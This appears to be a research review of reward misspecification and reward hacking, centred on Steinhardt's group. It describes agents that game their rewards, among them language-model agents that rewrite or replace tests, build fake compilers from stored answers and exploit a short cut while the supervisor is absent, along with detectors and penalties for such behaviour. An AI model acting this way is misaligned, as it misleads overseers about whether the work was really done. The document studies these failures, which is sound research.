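# Reward misspecification, sudden shifts in behaviour and in-context reward hacking: the work of Jacob Steinhardt's group

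## How a reward can be misspecified

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, to act in an environment, often a simulator, over a series of time steps. At each step the agent receives an observation and takes an action, and the environment returns a number, the reward. The agent chooses its actions using a rule called a policy, here usually a neural network, which a training algorithm repeatedly adjusts to increase the total reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (Fox, Lee and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard formula, in which training searches for the policy π that maximizes the expected sum of γᵗR(sₜ, π(sₜ)) over all steps t. Here sₜ is the state of the environment, π(sₜ) is the action the policy picks in that state, and R is the reward function. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

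Designers can tell the agent what they want only through R, and most of what they want is hard to write as a formula. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose reward would have to weigh arrival time against passenger comfort and traffic law. Many of these things are hard to measure reliably. The true reward, a score for what the designers want, is therefore often unavailable during training, and designers instead train the agent to raise a proxy reward, a score they can measure. Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the proxy reward and the true reward. Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy reward while doing badly on the true reward.

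Sometimes designers can spot the mismatch in advance. Fox and colleagues trained agents to give insulin to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, and the reward at each step was the negative of a medical risk score. Since every reward was negative and a run ended early if the patient's blood glucose reached a dangerous level, an agent could do best by driving blood glucose to that level as soon as possible. Fox and colleagues saw the problem and added a penalty of 100,000 points for ending a run this way.

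Two recent definitions of misspecification differ in how strict they are. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call a proxy misspecified whenever it fails to rank outcomes in the same order as the true reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, call it misspecified only if the policy it ranks highest earns less true reward than the best possible policy. A proxy that ranks two bad policies in the wrong order is therefore misspecified under the first definition but may not be under the second. Neither definition accounts for the agent's skill. A weak agent may never come near the policy that the proxy ranks highest, in which case the mismatch may do no harm.

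*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), from Jacob Steinhardt's group at UC Berkeley, found that the true reward often falls as agents get better at raising a proxy. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones, Jagadeesan and Steinhardt, 2024), from the same group, examined whether the same can happen with a language model already in use, without further training. In one example, which Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) retell in *LCO*, a GPT-4 agent revising tweets for engagement made them more toxic.

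### Three types of misspecification

Pan and colleagues sort misspecified rewards into three types and illustrate each with an example from road traffic. Suppose a city controls a few autonomous cars among many human drivers and wants short commutes with little acceleration. Hard acceleration burns fuel and raises carbon emissions.

In a misweighting, the proxy contains the right aims but gives them the wrong weights. For example, if the true reward is −(T + λA), where T is commute time, A is acceleration and λ is the weight that acceleration deserves, a misweighted proxy is −(T + λ′A) with λ′ smaller than λ. This proxy still ranks two policies correctly when one is better on both counts. It can misrank them only when one has a shorter commute but more acceleration, because it allows too much acceleration for each second saved.

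An ontological misspecification replaces the quantity that matters with a different one. For example, a designer might measure congestion by average commute time or average speed. The two are usually correlated, so the choice seems harmless.

In a scope misspecification, the reward measures the right sort of thing over too small an area or too short a time. For example, a city might monitor speed only on highways because monitoring every road is too expensive. An agent could then increase its reward by pushing congestion onto local streets.

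The types overlap, so they are most useful as a list of places to look for a mistake. One proxy that Pan and colleagues built for a simulated epidemic leaves out the political cost of restrictions. They class it as ontological, but leaving a term out is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so it could also count as misweighting. Another proxy tracks speed only near a highway merge, which both narrows the area measured and replaces commute time with speed.

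### Four simulators and nine proxies

Pan and colleagues wanted tasks in which several aims compete, as they do outside the laboratory. They took four existing simulators and wrote nine proxy rewards for them. They trained an agent on each proxy and then scored its behaviour by the true reward.

The traffic tasks run in a simulator that *Flow* (2017) introduced for roads shared between autonomous and human-driven cars. The simulated human drivers go as fast as they can but slow down when they get too close to the car in front. The policy controls only the autonomous cars. It observes the position and speed of each autonomous car and its neighbours ahead and behind, and sets the autonomous car's acceleration. One road layout has an on-ramp joining a highway. The other is a bottleneck in which four lanes narrow to two and then to one, with one to four autonomous cars among ten to twenty human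 drivers.

In the COVID task, the agent plays the government of a simulated community. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies* (Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues, 2020) introduced the simulator, and Pan and colleagues gave it population and infection figures from Austin, Texas. Each day the agent sees test results but not the true number of infections, and it raises, lowers or keeps the current stage of regulation, which runs from 0 to 4. Stage 0 imposes no restrictions. Stage 1 asks sick people to stay at home and limits the size of gatherings. Stage 2 adds masks and closes schools and hair salons. Stage 3 bans all gatherings, and stage 4 also closes offices and most shops.

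Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, print the COVID reward in full, and it shows how much one missing term can matter. Let C be the share of the population in critical condition, s the stage from 0 to 4, and Δs the change in stage since the day before. The proxy without political cost is

−10C − 0.1(s/4)^1.5 − 0.02|Δs|.

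The true reward subtracts one more term on days when the government tightens the rules by a stage. This penalty depends on ρ, the share of people who were infected, critically ill or dead the day before. If ρ was below 0.5%, the penalty is 10 × ((0.005 − ρ)/0.005)², and otherwise it is zero. Tightening the rules when ρ is zero therefore incurs a penalty of 10 points, as much as a hundred days at the strictest stage. At 0.25% the penalty is 2.5 points. The proxy omits this term, so an agent trained on it gets no extra penalty for early restrictions.

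Riverraid is an Atari game in which the agent flies a plane over a river and destroys enemies. The agent sees the screen's raw pixels and picks one of eighteen actions, each a movement or a shot. For one of the two proxies, Pan and colleagues rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, which they call a "pacifist run", and used the game's score as the true reward.

The fourth simulator is the one Fox and colleagues used for diabetes. Every five minutes, the agent sees the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses and decides how much insulin to give. A run lasts 5,760 steps, or twenty days, in the set-up that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2025) describe. Too little insulin leads to high glucose and long-term damage, and too much leads to low glucose, which can cause coma or death. The proxy is a medical measure of that risk.

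The true reward in the glucose task is less obvious. Pan and colleagues imagine a patient with little money who would choose the cheapest treatment over the safest, counting $0.32 for a unit of insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit. Their summary gives low health risk as the objective, but their discussion treats expected cost as the true reward and health risk as the proxy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2025) did the reverse, using cost as the proxy and health as the true reward. Either version works as a test because the two scores can diverge, but the task is weak evidence about what patients want.

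The same caution applies to the COVID simulator, because Kompella and colleagues call their own conversion of regulation stages into reward points arbitrary and say that real policymakers would use actual economic costs. In all four simulators, the "true" reward is only the score the experimenters chose to represent what the designers want.

| Simulator | True reward | Proxy reward | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
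| Traffic | Short commutes, little acceleration | Penalizes acceleration too little | Misweighting |
| Traffic | As above | Penalizes lane changes too little | Misweighting |
| Traffic | As above | Uses speed in place of commute time | Ontological |
| Traffic | As above | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope |
| COVID | Balance of health, economic and political cost | Penalizes health cost too little | Misweighting |
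| COVID | As above | Leaves out political cost | Ontological |
| Riverraid | Points, with smooth movement | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting |
| Riverraid | Game score | Rewards survival and penalizes shooting | Ontological |
| Glucose | Low expected cost of treatment | Uses health risk in place of cost | Ontological |

Only one of the nine is a scope misspecification, so the set provides little evidence about that type in general. Two later papers each use the traffic, COVID and glucose tasks: *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* and *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (2026).

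### The highway merge in numbers

The best-known of the nine proxies rewards average speed, although the city's actual goal is a short average commute. Average speed is a plausible proxy. It is the simulator's default reward, as Steinhardt mentions in the talk *Aligning Massive Models* (2023), and Laidlaw and colleagues found that higher average speed went with shorter commutes under a common model of human driving.

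However, merging slows other cars down. A Robohub article about the traffic benchmarks describes how a car that merges aggressively sends a shockwave down the highway and lowers the average speed of all the cars. An agent rewarded for a high average speed can avoid this by timing the merge well. It can also stop its car on the ramp and never merge, as the larger networks in the 2022 experiments learned to do.

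A small calculation with invented numbers shows why stopping increases the reward. Twenty cars on the main road and one autonomous car on the ramp each have 1,000 metres to drive. If the autonomous car merges, the main-road cars drive at 17 m/s and it drives at 15 m/s. If it stops, the main-road cars drive at 20 m/s, and it stands still until the run ends after 300 seconds, which is counted as its commute time.

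| | Car merges | Car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Mean speed | (20 × 17 + 15) / 21 = 16.9 m/s | (20 × 20 + 0) / 21 = 19.0 m/s |
| Commute on the main road | 1,000 / 17 = 58.8 s | 1,000 / 20 = 50 s |
| Commute of the merging car | 1,000 / 15 = 66.7 s | 300 s |
| Mean commute | (20 × 58.8 + 66.7) / 21 = 59.2 s | (20 × 50 + 300) / 21 = 61.9 s |

By the proxy, stopping is clearly better, since mean speed rises by 2.1 m/s. By the true reward it is worse, since the mean commute grows by 2.7 seconds. (The calculation leaves acceleration aside.)

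The two averages diverge because a car's speed can fall no lower than zero, but its travel time keeps growing while it is stopped. By stopping, the autonomous car takes only its own 15 m/s out of the total speed, while the other twenty cars together add 60 m/s. The twenty main-road drivers save a combined 176 seconds, but the one on the ramp loses 233. In ordinary driving few cars stand still for long, so the two averages differ little.

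Mean commute time is also a fragile measure here. If the run lasted only 200 seconds, the stopped car would count for 200 and the mean commute would be 57.1 seconds, better than with merging. Stopping gives the lower mean in any run shorter than about 243 seconds. With 27 cars on the main road instead of 20, stopping would win on both measures even in a 300-second run. In either case, the driver on the ramp would be just as stuck. A short run ends before that driver's delay has grown large enough to outweigh the time the others save, which is a scope misspecification in the reward that was supposed to be the true one.

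## When more capable agents do worse

Only the larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp, and they scored better on the proxy than the smaller ones. To find out how general this pattern is, Pan and colleagues varied the agent's optimization power, which they define as the range of policies the agent can effectively search. They measured it in four ways.

The main measure was model size. For each proxy they trained networks of different widths and depths, varying the number of parameters (the adjustable weights) by two to four orders of magnitude, depending on the simulator. They used each of the other measures as a check in a single simulator. In Riverraid they varied the number of training steps. In the traffic task they varied the precision of the agent's actions by rounding each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a number ε, so that a smaller ε gave finer control. In the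 COVID task they varied the quality of the agent's observations by changing how much of the population was tested at random.

As the networks grew, the true reward fell under five of the nine proxies. Under four of these, it fell abruptly at a certain size while the proxy reward rose. Pan and colleagues call such a threshold a phase transition. The four are the traffic proxies that penalize lane changes too little, use speed in place of commute time, or measure speed only near the merge, and the COVID proxy that leaves out political cost. Under the fifth, the glucose proxy, the true reward fell without an abrupt shift. It did not fall under the traffic proxy that penalizes acceleration too little, the COVID proxy that penalizes health cost too little, or either Riverraid proxy.

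Only one of the four misweighted proxies did harm, compared with three of the four ontological ones. This may be because a misweighted proxy still contains every term of the true reward and can only get the trade-offs between them wrong. But nine handwritten proxies are too few to establish this, and the COVID proxy without political cost could count as either type.

### What the larger agents did differently

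In the merge task, the smaller networks let the autonomous cars join the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly, while the larger networks kept the autonomous cars on the ramp.

In the COVID task, the larger networks tightened restrictions earlier than the smaller ones. This kept both the number of patients in intensive care and the average level of restrictions low, which the proxy rewards. The true reward fell because it penalises early tightening. Whether the larger agents governed worse depends on whether that penalty is justified, and a reader who thinks early restrictions are worth their political downsides would consider the proxy the better measure.

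More capable agents did not do worse in Riverraid when the proxy rewarded a "pacifist run". Larger networks steered better, so they shot less and survived longer. Because the game awards points for passing checkpoints, surviving longer raised the game score as well as the proxy. Some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting, but this did not reverse the overall trend.

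In the glucose task, larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but gave more insulin. At the assumed prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, extra insulin saves money only if it prevents more than one visit per 4,219 units or so. For a patient who receives ten extra units a day, that is about one visit every 422 days. The larger networks' treatment prevented too few visits to make up for the extra insulin, so it cost more overall. This counts as a failure only for someone who puts cost ahead of the patient's health.

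Pan and colleagues tested whether the harmful proxies were related to the true reward by calculating the correlation between the two over 30 runs of the same policy. They did this for a policy from early in training and for the one with the highest proxy reward. The correlation was usually lower for the trained policy but still positive, and it was negative only in the merge task with speed as the proxy. A positive correlation offers limited protection because it measures how the two rewards vary together between runs of one policy, whereas training changes the policy. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes how training on a correlated proxy can increase the true reward at first, then reduce it once the agent reaches policies for which the correlation no longer holds. The paper finds that this happens with high probability across a wide range of environments and pairs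 of rewards.

### Steinhardt's argument about trends

Steinhardt placed the result in a wider argument in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, an essay published on January 11, 2022, the day after the paper appeared. He uses "emergence" for any change in kind that comes from an increase in scale, and "phase transition" for the cases where the change is sharp. A small amount of uranium does nothing special, but a large amount packed densely enough starts a nuclear reaction, which is a phase transition. The division of labour is emergence without a phase transition, because the change was gradual. In small populations nearly everyone had to farm or hunt, and as communities grew, more and more people could do other work. Steinhardt had discussed both ideas three months earlier in Stanford CRFM's *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021), using melting ice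 as the example of a phase transition.

His target is the habit, which he attributes to most machine-learning researchers, of forecasting AI by extending measured trends. He lists four occasions on which more scale changed the field in kind:

- around 1995, cheap storage made it practical to learn from large datasets;
- around 2015, faster hardware made deep neural networks practical;
- in 2020, large language models turned out to pick up tasks from a few examples in their input;
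- in 2021, researchers described "grokking", in which a network that has memorized its training data suddenly begins to generalize after much more training.

The intervals between these dates get shorter. Anyone who extrapolates from that should expect other trends to break more and more often, and so should trust extrapolation less. Steinhardt concludes that future systems will fail in ways that present ones do not, and that people should start working on those failures before they appear.

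Four dates that Steinhardt chose himself are thin support for his claim about acceleration. He concedes in a footnote that selection bias and recency probably affect the list, though he expects the point to survive a more careful one. The reward-hacking result appears separately from these four, in a further list of examples that he considers less clear-cut individually. He also writes that empirical findings often generalize surprisingly far, so he does not reject extrapolation altogether.

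### How good is the evidence for a threshold?

Pan and colleagues mark the phase transitions with dashed lines on their plots but do not test how sharp they are. If each network is five times as large as the one before, a steady decline over a fivefold increase in size will look like a step.

A related dispute concerns whether language models gain abilities suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that reports of such jumps were artefacts of all-or-nothing scores, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Suppose a model must get ten digits right to earn any credit, and its chance of getting each digit right rises from 80% to 95%. Its chance of a fully correct answer then rises from 11% to 60%, although its skill improved only modestly. Barez and colleagues accept that this explains some cases but point to sharp transitions in continuous measures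 as well. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), another survey, gives an example in which models learned facts from synthetic biographies. Even the validation loss, a continuous measure of prediction error, showed a transition at a certain model size.

The objection about scoring is weak against the 2022 results, because the simulators add up rewards over many time steps and have no pass mark. Chance in training is a more serious concern, because networks of the same size can learn different policies when only the random seed differs. If half the networks of some middling size learned to merge and half learned to stop, the average true reward could decline gradually with size, while a plot with one network per size would show a sudden drop at a size set partly by luck. Distinguishing a sudden drop from a gradual decline takes several training runs at each of many closely spaced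 sizes. The behaviour is better evidence than the curves that the policy changes in kind, since stopping on the ramp is plainly different from merging, but it does not show how suddenly that change happens.

Tests with other measures of optimization power complicate the result further. When Pan and colleagues gave the traffic agent finer actions, the true reward fell while the proxy reward stayed roughly constant. Better observations in the COVID task had a similar effect, with a slight fall in the true reward. These agents had more policies to choose from but gained almost no proxy reward, so we can't say that they sacrificed the true reward for a higher score. More likely, many policies earn nearly the same proxy reward but differ widely in true reward, and nothing in training favours the better ones.

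One Riverraid proxy, which puts too little weight on smooth movement, did no harm as networks grew, so it counts among the four harmless ones. With longer training, however, the true reward first rose along with the proxy and then fell. The figure of five out of nine therefore describes the effect of network size, and a proxy that was harmless in that test could still do harm with more training.

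### Larger language models under training

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, repeated the basic experiment with language models. They converted a set of small grid-based safety puzzles into text and trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, on them. In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a track, but the proxy gives points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. In Absent Supervisor, a short cut crosses a tile where the agent loses points only while a supervisor is present, though the designers want the agent to behave the same way whether or not the supervisor is there.

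Training produced a gap between proxy and true reward at every model size. Before training, all four models scored near the minimum and showed no comparable gap. In Boat Race, the models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. At both 7 and 14 billion parameters, the proxy reward reached about 22 while the true reward ended near zero. Completing laps would have earned a true reward of roughly 50.

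In Absent Supervisor, larger models still exploited the short cut, but they did better on the true reward, the reverse of what happened in the merge task. The true reward stayed near zero in the small models, reached about 10 in two of three runs at 7 billion parameters, and rose to about 25 at 14 billion. The proxy reward was about 25 at 7 billion and 40 at 14 billion. By these rounded figures the gap was about 15 points at both sizes, although Çağatan and Zhao describe it as narrower at 14 billion. Because their budget was tight, they had to end the 14-billion-parameter runs on both puzzles before training had settled.

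They attribute the failures to the models being competent from the start. Even the smallest model can read the grid and head for the nearest reward, so it earns points at once and never tries the route where it would discover something better. If they are right, there may be no threshold between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, because every model is already skilled enough to find the exploit. The smallest traffic networks were harmless because they lacked that skill.

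In the same work, comparisons of models without further training suggest that another kind of capability, reasoning at length before acting, can help. Two versions of a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model played Boat Race without being told the goal. The reasoning version completed laps and averaged 48 points of true reward, while the ordinary version averaged −9. Telling the ordinary version to complete laps raised its score only to 22.

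### Do stronger coding models cheat less?

Programming offers a natural proxy, since developers often judge an AI agent's code by whether it passes a set of tests. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a parser for a simple data format to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features. Hidden tests combined the same features, as real use would. The measure of reward hacking is the gap

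Δ = (share of visible tests passed) − (share of hidden tests passed).

Nearly every model passed almost all the visible tests. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had smaller gaps, though even the strongest had some gap. This is weaker evidence that capability reduces reward hacking than it appears, because when every model's visible score is close to 1, Δ is close to 1 minus the hidden score. Ranking models by Δ therefore largely ranks them by how well they program. Zhao and colleagues' own inspection supports this reading, since they found that deliberate exploits were rare and that agents far more often wrote features that worked separately but failed together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its parts did not share the information they needed.

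Other results from the same experiments are closer to the 2022 finding. The gap among the worst runs (the 90th percentile) grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Longer searches for better code did not remove the gap and often made the worst cases worse. In one run, an agent first wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later wrote a fake one that looked up stored answers to the visible tests and passed 97% of them, but none of the hidden ones. The search procedure selected the fake because its proxy score was higher. More optimization lowered the true score here even though the underlying model did not change.

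Comparisons across models show no consistent relationship between capability and cheating. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports that Anthropic's reasoning models cheated less as they became more capable, while OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 cheated at a higher rate on ambiguous problems. In *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), which tested eight models on twenty tasks, recent Claude models no longer showed the cheating that users had reported in earlier ones. These trends may reflect companies' training methods more than the models' capability, so the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) does not infer a general effect of scale. It cites a comparison in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited its tests in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a version of it with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. Because the two belong to the same model family, the difference suggests an effect of training rather than size.

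A falling rate of cheating can also mislead if the problems stay the same. *EvilGenie* leaves open the possibility that newer models still cheat, but on harder tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that cheating rose steadily with difficulty for most of five models playing text games, and in *Coding or Cheating?* more of the models tended to cheat on the harder tasks.

### When honest work stops paying

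Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, directly tested a plausible mechanism for the effect of difficulty. They trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, to solve programming problems. A solution earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. The models could also rewrite the tests, though no prompt suggested it. Wu and Tang call the set-up a stress test because developers can usually prevent this hack by restricting access to the tests.

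Both models went through the same three phases in all five repetitions. For about ten training steps, they often rewrote the tests but gained little because their code failed the new tests. They then tried to solve the problems honestly, with modest success. After about 25 steps, they went back to replacing the tests, now with print statements that could not fail, and this soon became their main behaviour.

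Wu and Tang tested whether a shortage of honest reward caused the return to hacking. They limited how many correct solutions could count in each training step. As they lowered the limit from 50 to 10, the honest phase got shorter and the hacking returned sooner. When they used easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never went back to hacking, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer, did.

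A more capable model can therefore get more reward both from doing the intended task and from exploiting loopholes, and what it does depends on which skill has grown faster relative to the task. The stopped car fits this account, since merging well could never produce as high an average speed as staying off the highway. The true reward does not always fall when hacking begins. *Countdown-Code* (2026) compared models trained on a puzzle where they could cheat, and found that when cheating began, true reward fell for two of them but only plateaued for two others.

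### Forecasting the shift

If hacking takes over abruptly, Steinhardt's argument suggests that developers will struggle to predict it. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found in *SimHack* that it can sometimes be predicted. They define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of a model's sampled answers are hacks, and they collected 325 training runs on programming problems with two known loopholes. A model's rate of hacking before training was not enough to predict the onset, since some models that hacked more at the start reached it later. Sampling more answers per problem led to an earlier onset, probably because a rare hack is then more likely to appear and earn a reward. Ordering the problems from easy to hard also tended to make the onset earlier.

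Their simulator ignores the network's weights. For each problem it tracks the probabilities S that an answer will be correct, a hack or something else, and updates them after each batch of answers B. In simplified form the rule is

S(next) ∝ α(B) × S + β(B),

where α strengthens or weakens existing tendencies and β carries over what the model learned from other problems. Deng and colleagues fitted the rule to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and used it to forecast runs of a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new training set-ups. Because repeated runs of one set-up reach the onset at different steps, they compared the predicted median onset with the observed one, and the two differed by 11.3% on average. Estimating the median from five real runs of the larger model gave an average error of 23.5%.

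This partly answers Steinhardt. Extending a line through early hacking rates would have failed, but a model of how rewards reinforce behaviour carried over to a network nearly seven times as large. The forecasts still depend on knowing the loophole, because the simulator starts from sample answers that researchers have already sorted into honest and hacked. Forecasting the merge task this way would have required someone to think of a car stopped on the ramp before any network tried it.

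## Detecting and preventing a policy that hacks its reward

A designer who did not foresee a particular failure, such as a car stopping on the ramp, may still notice that a new policy behaves differently from one that people have checked. Pan and colleagues built a test called Polynomaly around this idea. They reasoned that if behaviour can change abruptly at a phase transition, developers need a way to recognize a bad policy when it appears.

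In this test, a detector must label an unknown policy as acceptable or problematic. It also receives a trusted policy, which people have found acceptable though not the best possible. It can run policies in the simulator but never sees the true reward.

### The baseline detectors

Pan and colleagues supplied three simple detectors, which all follow the same steps:

1. Run the unknown policy and record the states it visits.
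2. At each of those states, work out how likely each policy is to take each action.
3. Measure the distance between the two sets of probabilities.
4. Combine the distances into one score, using either their mean or their range. A higher score means a more suspicious policy.

One distance they used is the Hellinger distance. If the trusted policy takes action i with probability pᵢ and the unknown policy takes it with probability qᵢ, the distance is √(1 − Σ√(pᵢqᵢ)). It is 0 when the policies agree and 1 when they have no action in common. Suppose that on some day in the COVID task the trusted policy lowers, keeps or raises the stage of regulation with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, while the unknown policy does so with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The distance is then about 0.49. The other distance, Jensen-Shannon, is based on how far each distribution lies from the average of the two.

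Pan and colleagues tested the detectors on five subtasks. Their main measure was AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen problematic policy higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one, where guessing gives 50%.

| Subtask | Policies | Problematic | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, misweighting | 10 | 7 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
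| Merge, scope | 16 | 9 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, ontological | 23 | 7 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, misweighting | 12 | 9 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, ontological | 13 | 6 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector falls below 60% on at least one subtask. The range works best on the two ontological subtasks and worst on the other three, possibly because a policy that tightens restrictions early behaves normally on most days, so its few unusual days widen the range but barely move the mean. A designer who doesn't know what kind of mistake the proxy contains would not know which detector to trust.

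The test is also very small. It has 74 policies, all labelled by one author. In the COVID subtask, 6 problematic and 7 acceptable policies make 42 pairs, so 88.1% means the detector ranked 37 pairs correctly. Random scores would do at least that well about 1% of the time, but this is weaker evidence because 88.1% is the best COVID result in a table of fifteen. The first subtask has only three acceptable policies, so each accounts for a third of the AUROC.

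Pan and colleagues also report the F-1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged policies that are problematic) and recall (the share of problematic policies that the detector flags). It equals 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts correct flags, FP false alarms and FN misses. They report the score at the threshold that maximises it. A detector that flags all n policies, k of which are problematic, scores 2k/(k + n). For the merge subtask with misweighting, this is 14/17, or 0.824. All three detectors also score 0.824 on this subtask, so by this measure they do no better than flagging every policy.

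Even with more data, a detector that measures distance from the trusted policy could flag an improvement, because the trusted policy is only acceptable and a better one has to differ from it somewhere. Pan and colleagues also warn that if developers use a detector during training, the policy will be optimized against it and may learn to behave badly in ways the detector misses.

### Anomaly detection for coding agents

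Polynomaly seems to have had little later use, but its framing has carried over to language models. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, follow Pan and colleagues in treating reward hacking detection as anomaly detection. Their data set, TRACE, contains 517 transcripts of coding agents, 249 of them benign. An AI agent generated the transcripts, and three software engineers checked them.

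This version has no trusted policy. The model acting as detector reads up to ten transcripts together, so that it can learn from the benign ones what normal work looks like. GPT-5.2, the best model tested, had an F1 score, averaged over the hacked and benign classes, of 63% in this setting and 45% when it judged transcripts one at a time. Since about half the transcripts contain a hack, random guessing would score about 50%, so judging transcripts one at a time was no better than guessing. Detection improved as the share of benign transcripts in a group rose.

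The models had more trouble with hacks that can be recognized only by understanding the code's purpose than with those visible in its form. The human reviewers handled both kinds well. Because the hacks are synthetic, the scores may not carry over to exploits that agents discover in training.

### Where a policy goes

Laidlaw and colleagues found a better way to compare policies, using the states they reach. A policy's occupancy measure μ gives the share of its time that it spends in each combination of state and action, with later steps counting for less. In symbols,

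μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) E[Σₜ γᵗ 1{sₜ = s, aₜ = a}],

where the indicator 1{…} equals 1 when the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t, and 0 otherwise. A policy's average reward depends only on this measure, so two policies with the same occupancy earn the same reward whatever the reward function is.

Two policies can take similar actions in each state and still have very different occupancy. For example, a safe driver on a cliff road never swerves over the edge, while another driver has a 0.1% chance of doing so each second. Their action probabilities are almost identical, but after 1,000 seconds the second driver has a 63% chance of having gone over. Laidlaw and colleagues show a more gradual version of this effect in the glucose task, where a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step leaves the patient with glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

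The opposite can also happen. In a small grid world, a robot should water tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered. The policy that goes to the sprinkler is closer to a safe policy in its actions than the best watering policy is, but the watering policy is closer in occupancy because it and the safe policy both spend most of their time with the tomatoes. In an early version of the work, occupancy predicted whether a policy was hacking its reward much more accurately than action probabilities did, which suggests that Polynomaly's detectors compare the wrong thing.

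### A guarantee based on correlation

The 2025 version of the work by Laidlaw and colleagues starts from a base policy, which serves as the trusted policy. They call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r, with r above zero, over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Elsewhere the two rewards may differ in any way. A policy trained on such a proxy hacks it if it earns less true reward than the base policy, which means the designer would have been better off not training at all. This definition depends on the base policy, though. If the base policy is very poor, a trained policy can also perform poorly without counting as hacking.

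Stopping on the ramp fits the definition, since human drivers hardly ever do it and it earns less true reward than their ordinary driving.

Their main theorem shows that the damage is limited if the new policy's occupancy, μ_new, stays close to the base policy's, μ_base. It measures the difference with the χ² divergence, the average under the new policy of μ_new/μ_base − 1. If the base policy spends 1% of its time stopped and the new one spends 50%, then χ² is about 24 even if nothing else changes. The more common KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the same ratio, is only about 1.6. The χ² divergence therefore penalizes behaviour that is rare under the base policy much more heavily than the KL divergence does.

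Let P be the gain in proxy reward over the base policy and G the gain in true reward, each in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The theorem states that

G ≥ (P − √((1 − r²) χ²)) / r.

The proof rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, then subtracts r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder has mean 0 and variance 1 − r² under the base policy. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, moving to the new occupancy can raise the remainder's average by at most √(1 − r²) × √χ². Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

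With r = 0.6, a policy that gains 1.8 on the proxy at a χ² of 4 must gain at least (1.8 − 1.6)/0.6 = 0.33 in true reward. If χ² is 9, the bound becomes −1 and the true reward may have fallen. The proxy gain can never exceed √χ², so at this correlation the theorem guarantees an improvement only when the proxy gain is more than 80% of that maximum. At r = 0.3, it must be more than about 95%. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that in some environments the bound is not positive for any policy, even though a policy better on both rewards exists. The bound does not apply to a policy that enters states the base policy never visits. A designer can still train safely by maximizing the bound, because the base policy scores zero on it, but the true reward may not improve.

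They also prove that for almost any penalty on differences in actions, there is an environment in which a policy improves the penalized score while its true reward falls below that of the base policy.

### What the penalty achieved

To apply the theorem, Laidlaw and colleagues train the policy to maximize the proxy reward minus λ√χ². The theorem gives λ = σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the base policy. They can't calculate occupancy exactly in a large simulator, so they train a discriminator network to tell which policy a state and action came from. Its output estimates the logarithm of μ_new/μ_base, and the training algorithm lowers the reward wherever that ratio is high.

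They tested this on three of the 2022 simulators. The base policy imitated a standard model of human driving in the traffic simulator, a mix of real and handwritten strategies in the pandemic simulator, and a conventional insulin controller in the glucose simulator. In the glucose task, the patient's health is the true reward and the cost of insulin is the proxy, the reverse of the 2022 setup. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands.

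| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy only | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy with χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy with χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

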